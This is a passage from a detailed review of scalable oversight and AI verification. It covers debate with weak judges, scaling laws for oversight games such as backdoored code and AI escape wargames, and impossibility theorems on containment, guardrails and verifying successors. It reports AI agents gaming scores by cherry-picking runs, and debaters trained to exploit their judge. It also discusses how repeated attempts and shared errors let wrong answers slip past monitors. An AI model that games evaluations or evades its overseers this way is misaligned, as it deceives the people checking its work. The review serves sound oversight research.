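| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions. The rate of such mistakes fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

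In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. Those judges also checked less after hearing the critic, and treated its opinion as evidence. This suggests testing whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions before relying on debate, though Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The critic also had no reason to lie, so these experiments show that an honest, capable critic can help a weak judge, which is less than the theory of debate promises.

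In part of a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a true and a false statement.

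With a single judge, debate corrected some false beliefs and raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a consultant produced no improvement. The gain is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is too low to make these judges reliable. The percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92, and 92 coin tosses would give at least 53 heads about 9% of the time.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop may be due to chance. Both models started out far more accurate than the human judges, probably because they already knew much of the material, so debate had fewer errors to correct.

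Weak judges may do better with a format other than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a consensus, which the judge then checks. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% or 4% worse. These results come from one pair of consultants, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Because the judge no longer hears an opponent, the format relies on the two models not sharing a mistake or colluding.

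### How far apart the models can be

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the capability gap grows. They had many pairs of models play games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other to prevent it, and gave each model *Elo ratings*, the scores that chess players use. In an evenly balanced game, a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins one time in eleven:

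1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11

They also measured each model's general ability by its rating in a public chatbot ranking. From the trends, they estimated how often oversight with the best number of intermediate overseers would succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
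| Mafia | Identify a hidden traitor among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping a company | 9.4% |

Debate is the only one of these games about judging answers. Its success rate looks much better than it is, because a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The trend in debate was more hopeful, since better judges did better. Stronger debaters gained no advantage, partly because each debater faces an opponent who can expose its weak arguments.

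The same study calculated when a chain of overseers would help. In such a chain, a trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probability that the whole chain works is the product of the probabilities for each step.

Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer, and the game is even between models of equal ability. A single direct check succeeds about 1% of the time. A chain of two 400-point steps succeeds with probability 1/11 × 1/11, or 0.8%, which is slightly worse. But if the game gives the overseer an 800-point advantage over a model of equal ability, a direct check succeeds half the time, and a chain of five 160-point steps succeeds 88% of the time. A chain therefore helps only if the game already favours the overseer.

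The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that any model that passes its check can be trusted to check the next one. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that in practice errors could build up across steps. They also prompted models to play the deceptive role, and a model with its own reasons to deceive may behave differently.

### Many attempts at one judge

These experiments measure the judge's average accuracy on answers that nobody selected for their effect on the judge. In use, a model can often try again, which makes the judge more likely to accept a wrong answer eventually, even if its error rate is low. A judge that accepts 1% of wrong answers has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 independent wrong attempts, and over a 99% chance for 500.

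A model's attempts to get a wrong answer past the judge are rarely independent. If it repeats one mistake a hundred times, the judge may catch it every time, but varying the answers makes it more likely that one gets through. Training the model against the judge raises the risk further. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which debaters trained with a weaker judge got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

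Even when the answer key is correct, agents can raise their scores by selecting among results. Wen and colleagues let their agents submit any number of predictions and scored each submission. Some agents reran a method with different random starting points and kept the run that scored best. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very strict, about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

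A judge could accept at most about one wrong answer in 100 million if the chance of it accepting any wrong answer over a million independent wrong attempts is to stay below 1%. By the rule of three, confirming this rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 million test cases with no mistakes.

### Mistakes that models share

Adding a second judge helps less when the two judges tend to make the same mistakes. If each judge accepts 1% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one wrong answer in 10,000. But if the second judge accepts half of the wrong answers that the first accepts, both will accept one in 200, fifty times as many.

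Evidence from 2025 suggests that models' mistakes are far from independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of benchmark questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each model picked at random from the three wrong options on a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even across companies.

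In another 2025 study, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. They also found that a strong student model gained more from a weak supervisor when the two models had different knowledge. Like Kim and colleagues, they saw mistakes become more alike as models improved.

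Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, so the degree to which models' errors overlap may differ for essays or research plans. The overlap is still a serious problem for oversight, because a judge's approval is least informative when the judge shares the other model's misconception, and we can't tell from the judge's confidence when this has happened.

### Combining several weak verifiers

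Shared errors reduce the value of extra judges but don't necessarily eliminate it. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is no better than one judge. Real groups fall somewhere in between.

Weaver, a method that Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues published in 2025, combines many imperfect verifiers and gives more weight to those that seem more accurate. The researchers used the open model Llama 3.3 70B to generate many candidate answers to mathematics and reasoning questions, then used Weaver to choose among them. The chosen answers were right 87.7% of the time on average, slightly above the 86.7% of o3-mini, a model OpenAI trained specially for reasoning. This is good evidence that weak verifiers can be much more useful together than alone.

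Weaver is weaker evidence about supervising a superior model, since some of its verifiers were as large as the model that wrote the answers. About one in eight of the chosen answers was wrong, with nothing to show which. Weaver also estimates its verifiers' accuracy mainly from how their verdicts agree, because correct labels are expensive. Verifiers that make the same mistake also agree, so this kind of method can overestimate their accuracy.

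Adding more judges may not improve accuracy. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven models that voted or discussed the debate, and found no significant gain in accuracy at any panel size. When the panel consisted of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern. Panels did help human judges, whose accuracy rose from 46% to 65% with a weighted vote.

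### Translating a claim for a sound checker

A more reliable option is to have a sound checker, such as Lean's kernel, make the final decision instead of the judge. The model translates the claim into a precise form, and the checker tests whether the evidence proves it. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue for this approach wherever people can state the rules exactly and checking takes few resources.

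The main example is sudoku. A neural network called SATNet solved 98.3% of the puzzles in its usual test, but only 3.2% when the puzzles had fewer starting digits. A newer network did much better on the harder puzzles. Even with 4,096 attempts at each puzzle and a vote among the results, though, it broke the rules in about 10% of them, failures that a few lines of ordinary code would always detect.

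Kong and colleagues contrast this with a system in which a network only reads the digits from a picture and a conventional solver does the rest. Its solutions always obey the rules, but if the network reads a 3 as an 8, the solver may correctly solve the wrong puzzle, so the error is now in the translation rather than the reasoning.

That can still be a large improvement, because a person can compare 81 squares with a picture much more easily than assess a long chain of reasoning. The improvement is smaller for a claim such as "this treatment is safe", where most of the difficulty is in deciding how to state the claim formally. Selection also becomes a problem again if a weak judge has to approve the translation, because a model could submit hundreds of slightly different translations until it finds one that it can prove and that the judge wrongly accepts as faithful.

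### How much an approval should count

A judge's approval can still be useful evidence where no sound checker applies. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. Its approval then raises the odds that an answer is right by a factor of 90. If half of all the answers are right, about 99% of the accepted ones are right.

On a hard research question, perhaps only one attempt in a thousand is right. Out of 100,000 attempts, the judge accepts 90 of the 100 right ones and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones. Only about 8% of the accepted answers are right. The judge is still valuable as a filter, because it reduces 100,000 candidates to 1,089 for someone to examine, but its approval is not enough to establish that an answer is right.

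The calculation also depends on the 1% rate holding for the answers in question, including any designed to fool the judge. People who rely on an approval should know how many attempts the judge rejected first. If it rejected ninety-nine, the model probably seldom gets this question right, so the hundredth answer deserves much less confidence than the judge's accuracy alone would imply.

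## Theorems said to rule verification out

The limits described so far come from cost, missing specifications and fallible judges, and better tools or more effort might reduce all of them. Several papers claim that mathematics makes it impossible for any verifier to establish that an advanced AI is safe. Most build on classical results about what computers can decide and what formal systems can prove. Those results are correct, but the papers' conclusions about AI are often much stronger than the results support.

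### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. This task is known as the *halting problem*. Suppose a program H could do it. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". H would be wrong about D in both cases.

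In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as deleting a file. By *Rice's theorem*, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. Given any program P, one can write a new program that runs P in isolation and then deletes a file. The new program deletes the file only if P stops, so a method that could always predict the deletion would solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether the code contains the word "delete", which a computer can easily check.

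The limit remains even if every program must come with a certificate, meaning evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle (2026) considers this requirement in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. If a program breaks a rule such as "never delete a file", the number of steps it takes to do so is enough to prove the violation. But no sound verifier can have a certificate for every program that obeys the rule. If one did, you could run any program while searching through all possible certificates, and eventually find either a deletion or a valid certificate, which would solve the halting problem. Every sound verifier therefore rejects some safe programs, however capable the prover is.

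One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it reaches one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸. But the conjecture is unproved, so nobody can currently certify that this short program is safe.

These results apply to methods that have to work for every program. They don't prevent anyone from proving things about a particular program, as the proof for insertion sort showed. Hard cases also seem to be rare among programs that nobody designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% of those with a known answer performed the forbidden action, and running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch all of them. But this rarity offers little protection against a capable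 AI that is trying to get past the gatekeeper, because it can write hard cases on purpose.

### Containing a superintelligence

The best-known application to AI is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). It treats a superintelligence as a program that takes the state of the world as input and acts on the world. To contain it, a control strategy must block the program whenever it would harm people and let it run otherwise. The paper reuses the construction above, replacing "delete a file" with "harm humans". A program written to run an arbitrary computation and then harm people will cause harm only if the computation stops, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is harmful.

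That is a theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues extend it from "every program" to a superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input, and they conclude that containing it is impossible. But the ability to run any program doesn't make a system's own effects undecidable. A Python interpreter can run any Python program, but without file access it won't delete a file, whatever it runs. The harm in such a case depends on what the system can reach, which engineers can sometimes limit without predicting what it will compute.

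Their definition of containment also requires the guard to allow every harmless action. A guard that blocks everything it can't prove harmless would prevent the harm, but it would fail this requirement because it would block some harmless actions too. The theorem rules out a perfect guard, but most people who want to contain an AI would accept an overcautious one if it left the AI useful enough.

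In a 2016 preprint of the paper, Alfonseca and colleagues compared judging a superintelligence to finding *busy beavers*, the simple machines that write the most symbols before stopping, among all machines with a given number of internal states. Nobody then knew the winner for five states. The best candidate wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 other machines seemed to run forever and nobody had proved that they did. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that judging a superintelligence would be harder still.

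In 2024 an online group called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case by proving in Coq that the old candidate was the winner among almost 17 trillion machines. No single method can find the winner for every number of states, and people may never solve the six-state case. But the five-state proof shows that people can sometimes answer every case they care about, even when the general problem is undecidable.

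### A program that uses the verifier's own verdict

Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. They call a system *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know", and *trusted* if people assume that it is accurate. They define *human-level reasoning* as the ability to solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

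Suppose the system, A, judges whether programs stop on every input. The proof uses a program G, which takes as input a program P and a record that supposedly lists every step A took when it examined P. G works as follows.

1. It checks the record. If the record isn't a genuine run of A on P, or doesn't end with the verdict that P always stops, G stops.
2. Otherwise, G runs P on the same two inputs and returns a different answer from P's.

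If A is accurate, G always stops, because checking the record takes finite time and G runs P only when A has correctly determined that P always stops.

But A can't conclude that G always stops. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of A's examination. G would then have to return an answer different from its own answer on the same input, which no program can do, so it would never finish and A's conclusion would be wrong. A can't conclude that G sometimes runs forever either, because that is false if A is accurate. An accurate system therefore has to answer "don't know".

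A person who trusts A can solve the problem by assuming that A is accurate and following the argument above to conclude that G always stops. A could use the same argument to conclude that G always stops if A is accurate, but if A announced without that condition that G always stops, the announcement would make the claim false. The person can announce it safely because G checks A's records and not the person's. Solving the problem takes no special human insight. A second AI system that trusted A could also do it, though one could write another program that posed the same problem for the second system.

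The person's proof also depends on trusting that A is accurate. If it is not, G may run forever, and the person's conclusion would then be wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan allow this trust to come from testing, in which case the "provably correct" solution rests on evidence much weaker than proof.

They define the three properties strictly and say that looser versions may be compatible. The result is about the worst case, so an accurate system could still solve a vast number of useful problems. They don't claim that human reasoning is generally superior. They argue that training A to handle G wouldn't avoid the result, because the improved system would have a new G. They also extend the theorem to properties such as never entering a harmful state, and to systems that give approximately correct probabilities.

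Another version adds a time limit. For any number of steps T, a person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that a particular program won't stop within T steps. A has to answer "don't know" about that program unless A itself runs for almost T steps. This limit doesn't depend on undecidability, because anyone could answer the question by running the program for T steps.

The theorem means that a sound verifier is incomplete, and it gives an explicit program, G, that the verifier can't accept. Nothing of value would be lost if the verifier rejected G. The difficulty is more serious when an AI has to approve a successor that reasons as it does. Löb's theorem, a result about systems that reason about their own proofs, creates a related problem in that case.

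### Chaitin's result and finite guardrails

Two further papers rely on *Kolmogorov complexity*, which measures how complicated a string of symbols is by the length of the shortest program that prints it. The first million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can calculate them. A list of the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the list.

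In 1974 Gregory Chaitin showed that such complexity is nearly impossible to prove. For any sound formal system there is a limit, and the system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above it, although almost all long strings do. Suppose a system could prove that some particular string has a complexity above a million bits. A program could search all possible proofs until it found one of this kind, and then print the string. If the program were 100,000 bits long, it would have printed a string that supposedly needs more than a million, so the system would have proved something false.

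In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied Chaitin's argument to guardrails, the rules and filters that stop a model from answering forbidden prompts. A journal version followed in May 2026. The next month, NIST announced that, according to the proof, there will always be a way to prompt an AI system to disregard its rules.

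The preprint's proof doesn't show this. It takes a forbidden prompt x and considers the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n". Chaitin showed that no checker can prove such statements for large n. But the statement is about how complex the prompt is, not whether it is forbidden or gets past a filter, and a filter can block a prompt without determining its complexity.

The announcement's claim even has a simple counterexample. Suppose a chatbot answers only a hundred approved, harmless questions. This is a finite set of guardrails, and no malicious prompt gets through. The chatbot would be almost useless, so a meaningful impossibility theorem has to require that the filter let ordinary prompts through, which Vassilev's theorem does not.

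Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. In the theorem, Vassilev claims that there is a true statement the checker can't prove. But in one of the proof's two cases the statement is false, and Vassilev treats the checker's failure to prove it as enough to establish the theorem. The length limit also makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, although it would be far too long to write down.

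Vassilev advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This is good advice, but the best support for it is experience. The preprint cites a large public competition in 2025 in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents had an almost perfect success rate.

### A test of Hasan's theorem

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on Vassilev's paper. Hasan represents each decision by an AI system as a record containing the input, the output and the policy that the output has to satisfy. He proves that for large enough n, no sound formal system can prove that a specific record both complies with its policy and has complexity above n. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above any given level of complexity.

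The theorem is correct, but follows directly from Chaitin's result. A proof of both halves of the statement would also prove the second half, which Chaitin had already shown to be unprovable. The theorem leaves open whether the first half, "x complies with the policy", is provable.

The following objection doesn't come from a published critique, but an example makes it easy to check. Suppose a policy forbids a car to exceed 50 km/h, and the record contains a million bits of random camera noise and a commanded speed of 40 km/h. A computer compares 40 with 50, and the steps of that comparison prove that the decision complies. It may be impossible to prove that the camera noise has high complexity, but checking compliance doesn't require that proof.

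The same reasoning works for any policy where compliance can be checked by a program that always finishes. If the program accepts x, the steps of its run amount to a proof that x complies. Every compliant x therefore has a proof, however complex x is, so Hasan's conclusion is false for all such policies. The conclusion is true for some other policies, such as "the program in the output never deletes a file", but because of Rice's theorem, not the complexity of x.

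Hasan's own recommendation also conflicts with the conclusion. Hasan suggests that each decision come with a proof of compliance that a verifier can check quickly. If a fixed verifier couldn't certify complex decisions, many of those proofs couldn't exist.

### Choosing programs that have proofs

Omohundro's general reply to undecidability is that nobody needs to verify every program. People can run only programs designed to be verified and refuse the rest. The theorems imply that some safe programs will be refused, but this matters only if people need one of them and can't find a substitute.

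Programmers who use Lean already write functions that can be proved to always finish, because Lean normally rejects a new function without such a proof. The proof is easy for insertion sort, since each step leaves a shorter list to sort. But consider a function that halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Nobody knows whether this finishes for every starting number, so Lean would reject it. If the programmer added a limit of a million steps, Lean would accept it.

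Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. These programs are much like the packet filters that Necula's proofs protected, and eBPF's verifier admits only those it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle's general point is that a gatekeeper needs a checkable set that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The set can leave out other safe programs. Such a set is easy to find if the requirements are modest, but none exists if the gatekeeper must admit every safe program.

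Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply in 2016. They wrote that formal verification suits restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but that a superintelligence can't be so restricted if it is to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This is an argument about what people will want from AI, not a theorem. It is plausible for the AI itself, but people can restrict what the AI produces instead. The agents that wrote the Signal proofs were unverified general-purpose systems, and the theorems they proved were about a messaging library. An AI could likewise design a vaccine by any method, although showing that the vaccine is safe would require a world model and clinical trials.

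A more ambitious idea is to build the AI so that its alignment can be proved. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) proposes designing alignment into the system and requiring that it always halts. A step limit is enough to guarantee halting. Alignment is much harder to build in, even when each part is safe on its own. For example, reading a private file and sending an email may each be harmless, but an agent that does one after the other can leak the file.

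### Finite machines

Undecidability also depends on unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. Pérez-Acle notes that exact evaluation is possible in the setting Melo and colleagues study, where systems are restricted and inputs have a fixed length.

This applies to a single, bounded run of a neural network. A language model carries out a fixed number of arithmetic operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word). If people also limit the length of the prompt and the answer, every run stops and there are finitely many runs. A computer could in principle try every prompt, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, as in the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks.

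*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also concerns how much computation verification takes. It argues that no verifier of a sufficiently general AI can be infallible, complete and fast enough to be practical all at once. Even in some limited environments, the worst cases are at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. But the paper accepts that practical methods give up one of the three. Proof checkers give up completeness, which doesn't make them unsafe.

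By contrast, a language model agent that can write notes to a file, read them back and run code can carry out any computation for which it has enough storage. The question "will this agent ever delete the database?" then includes cases like the Goldbach program, and it is undecidable if time and storage are unlimited. The agent's own computer is finite, but it has far too many possible states to check them all. An agent with internet access may also be able to use other people's computers, in which case nobody can say how much memory it has.

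A time limit makes the question decidable again, but answering it may still take a lot of computation. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about what programs do within T steps must, on some programs, take roughly as long as running them for T steps. The proof uses a short program that, like Turing's D, runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A similar result for memory applies directly to weak verifiers. A checker that is always right about programs with a given amount of memory needs almost as much memory itself, so one with much less must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer.

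Engineers can often avoid predicting what an agent will do. They can deny it permission to delete a database, for example, or have a monitor intercept every attempt. This works for actions that people can name in advance. A monitor can't intercept "harm" in general because harm isn't a single operation, so for most of what people fear from a capable agent, the missing specification is a bigger problem than undecidability.

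### Filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient external filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from innocent ones.

The main theorem of Ball and colleagues bears more directly on weak verifiers than undecidability does. The halting problem would defeat even a verifier far more capable than the system it checks, so it doesn't show what a verifier loses by being weaker. Ball and colleagues' theorem depends on the filter being weaker, since the filter must run much faster than the model. It also applies to prompts of ordinary, limited length, and it requires the filter to let innocent prompts through, so a filter that blocks everything is no counterexample.

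The theorem shows only that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that the ones they construct may behave in contrived ways. The filter may query the model during training but never has full access to its weights. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety needs access to the model's internals. This is a serious warning against relying on a weak judge that reads only a model's inputs, especially if the model's developer is untrustworthy. The theorem doesn't cover a verifier that rejects every request without a certificate, but such a verifier would reject most of what people ask a chatbot, because those requests have no specification.

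## Verifying a successor: self-reference and chains of verifiers

Most of those theorems concern an AI system that stays the same while it is checked. If an AI redesigns itself or builds a replacement, each new version needs its own check. One plan is for people to verify just the first system, which then verifies a second that is only somewhat more capable, and so on.

### The Gödel machine

In the purest version of this idea, a single program both writes and verifies its successor. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that may rewrite any of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

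The machine starts with an ordinary learning program, a proof searcher, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the rewards it can earn, the resources each operation uses, and whatever people know about its environment. The searcher runs small programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only with an axiom or a valid inference, so they can't make an invalid step. Once the searcher proves that a rewrite would bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher itself.

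The value of leaving the code alone includes the value of continuing to search. Suppose the machine's expected total reward is 100 if it never changes, and it finds a rewrite that would raise this to 110. If another hour of searching would lead to a rewrite worth 150, after subtracting the reward lost during that hour, then leaving the code alone for now is worth 150. This is more than the first rewrite is worth, so the machine can't prove that the first rewrite is better.

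The machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove, either because its axioms are too weak or the proof is too long for its time and memory. People adopt improvements on weaker evidence all the time, including most medicines, though Schmidhuber thinks this limit shouldn't worry anyone because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". The proof also covers only the rewards and the environment that the axioms describe. If someone wrote the wrong formula for the reward, the machine would make changes proven to increase the wrong reward.

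### Interactive proofs between generations

*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposes a chain of separate systems. People would build a safe first generation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and motivate it to prove the second generation safe. Each generation would be less capable than its successor, so it would check that successor with interactive proofs. Carlson calls the resulting induction a weak proof of safety because nobody has a precise definition of "safe".

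One of Carlson's examples is a test for whether anyone has tampered with the module that controls an AI's behaviour. The test turns the module and a stored reference copy into polynomials and compares their values at a random point. If the two modules behave differently, their polynomials will probably have different values there. In the procedure as written, however, the prover calculates both values, so a dishonest prover could report two equal numbers. To prevent this, the verifier would have to calculate the values itself, which is quick. It would also have to confirm that the AI runs the module it submitted. Even then, the test shows only that the module matches the reference copy, which may itself be unsafe.

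The hard part of the plan is stating the claim to be checked. Carlson concedes that nobody can yet describe ethical axioms precisely in general, and calls the methods necessary but not sufficient. Every generation that reuses a specification inherits any gap in it, but writing a new one to cover a successor's new abilities creates another chance to leave something out. Random error is a lesser concern, because if each check has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of accepting a false claim, the total chance of such an error over a thousand generations is below one in 10²⁷.

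### Löb's theorem and the successor

A deeper problem appears when a system has to prove in advance that its successor will act safely. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). In a simple case, a parent system takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe from a theory T, which is a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference. Its planned successor follows the same rule and uses the same theory, but is much better at finding proofs.

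The parent can't check the successor's future actions individually, because if it could predict them all, it would hardly need the successor. It therefore tries a general argument. Let b be any action, and let S be the statement "b is safe".

1. The successor takes action b only if it has found a proof of S in T.
2. If T proves S, then S is true.
3. So if the successor takes action b, b is safe.

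The parent can establish step 1 by studying the successor's code. But it must also prove step 2, and T is the only theory it has.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that this is impossible in every case where it would be useful. By *Löb's theorem*, if a theory T that includes basic arithmetic proves "if T proves S, then S", then T already proves S. The parent can therefore complete step 2 only for actions that T could prove safe without the argument. It would have to find those proofs one at a time, which is the work it was meant to hand over.

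The theorem follows from *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* of 1931, by which no consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A theory is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction. The derivation is short:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S".
2. Add "S is false" to T as an extra axiom, and call the result U.
3. In U, S is false, so it follows from the statement in step 1 that T doesn't prove S.
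4. If T doesn't prove S, adding "S is false" to T can't produce a contradiction. U has therefore proved that U is consistent.
5. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so "S is false" contradicts T. This means that T proves S.

We can't avoid the problem by adding an axiom that everything the theory proves, including with this axiom, is true. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged theory would prove every statement, so a system that used it could prove any action safe and any successor acceptable.

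### Theories that weaken down the chain

A system can justify trusting a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Let T₁ consist of a theory T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. A parent that uses T₁ can complete the argument for a successor that uses T₀, but that successor can do the same only for a system with a still weaker theory. If the first system starts with a hundred such assumptions, each about the theory that includes all the earlier ones, and each generation gives up one, none are left after a hundred generations.

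Proof checkers already run into this problem. In 2006 John Harrison used the proof assistant HOL Light to verify a model of its own logical core. He could prove the logic consistent if he removed its axiom that an infinite set exists. To prove the full logic consistent, he had to add an axiom to HOL Light that provides a larger infinity. The verified checker for Coq by Sozeau and colleagues similarly assumes a property of Coq's logic that implies its consistency, because that property can't be proved within Coq.

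The weakening may not matter much at first. The standard axioms of arithmetic are enough for most proofs about software, so a system that has given up ninety-nine extra assumptions may be just as useful as its ancestors. But the chain stops, and each system in it is less able than its parent to endorse a successor.

### The same axioms with more computing power

A successor can become far more capable than its parent without any new axioms, for example by running a million times faster or getting much better at guessing which lemma to try. A slow checker that uses the same axioms can then check its proofs. Lean's kernel did this for AlphaProof Nexus's solutions to Erdős problems, since the kernel and the prover both worked in Lean's logic. The kernel checked the steps but didn't have to prove that Lean's logic is sound, because people had already decided to trust it.

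*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, a blog post about AI systems that exchange code, distinguishes two kinds of compiler. A *certified* compiler comes with one general proof that it translates programs correctly, while a *certifying* compiler produces a new proof with each translation. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to certifying a successor in the first way, by proving in advance that whatever it decides will be safe, but not to requiring a proof with each program or action and checking it with a fixed checker.

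The post presents this as a hypothetical market in which AI systems sell new skills to one another, even to competitors. A buyer could check a signature to find out who wrote a skill, but not whether the skill was faulty. In one real case, a new maintainer of a popular JavaScript package added a hidden weakness that took effect only in certain circumstances involving bitcoin. A proof could rule out this kind of tampering if the buyer asked for proof of the right property. For example, proof that a skill stays within its own part of the memory doesn't show that it gives correct results or that its timing leaks no secrets.

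Checking everything separately requires a formal specification for every output, and the system can't use an output whose proof is missing or too long. It also can't adopt stronger axioms without people's approval, though this would rarely be a problem in practice because very few useful programs are known to need axioms beyond those of ordinary mathematics.

### Other ways round the obstacle

A system can also replace its proof checker if it proves that whatever the new checker accepts also has a proof, possibly a very long one, that the original checker would accept. Jared Davis's Milawa, built for his 2009 doctoral thesis, does this at each stage of a chain of checkers. The first is simple enough for a person to read. It verifies a second, which accepts larger steps and therefore shorter proofs, and the process continues with increasingly powerful checkers. The system doesn't have to prove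 that everything the original checker accepts is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the replacement.

The same method would let an AI approve a successor because the successor follows the current rules. But the AI would not have proved that those rules are safe, so people would still have to take responsibility for them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted something more ambitious, an agent that decides whether to build a successor by weighing the consequences, as it would for any other action. A special rule for successors also needs a definition of "successor". The definition should probably cover a slightly altered copy and a program that will run a factory, but it's less clear whether it should cover advice to someone designing another AI.

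Another option is to limit the length of the successor's proofs. T can prove "if T proves S in at most a million symbols, then S". There are finitely many proofs of that length, so a proof in T can check each one. If one of them proves S, then T proves S as well, and if none does, the condition is false, so the implication holds. Checking them all is infeasible in practice. In the 1980s Pavel Pudlák showed that some theories have much shorter proofs of a related statement, namely that no proof in the theory of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. But these proofs still get longer as n grows, which is a problem for a parent much slower than its successor.

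The parent could also give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong hadn't shown that such agents would build successors like themselves. The paper sketches some basic results of this kind for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome. It uses several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it saw its evidence.

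This looks like a sensible way to describe how people trust mathematics, since few mathematicians are troubled that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Suppose a parent is 99.9% sure that T proves only true statements. If every generation uses T, the remaining 0.1% doubt doesn't build up along the chain, because T is either sound for all of them or for none. Doubts about each new system's code do build up, because each generation brings a separate chance of missing a serious fault. If that chance is 0.1%, the chance of getting through a thousand generations without missing one is 37%.

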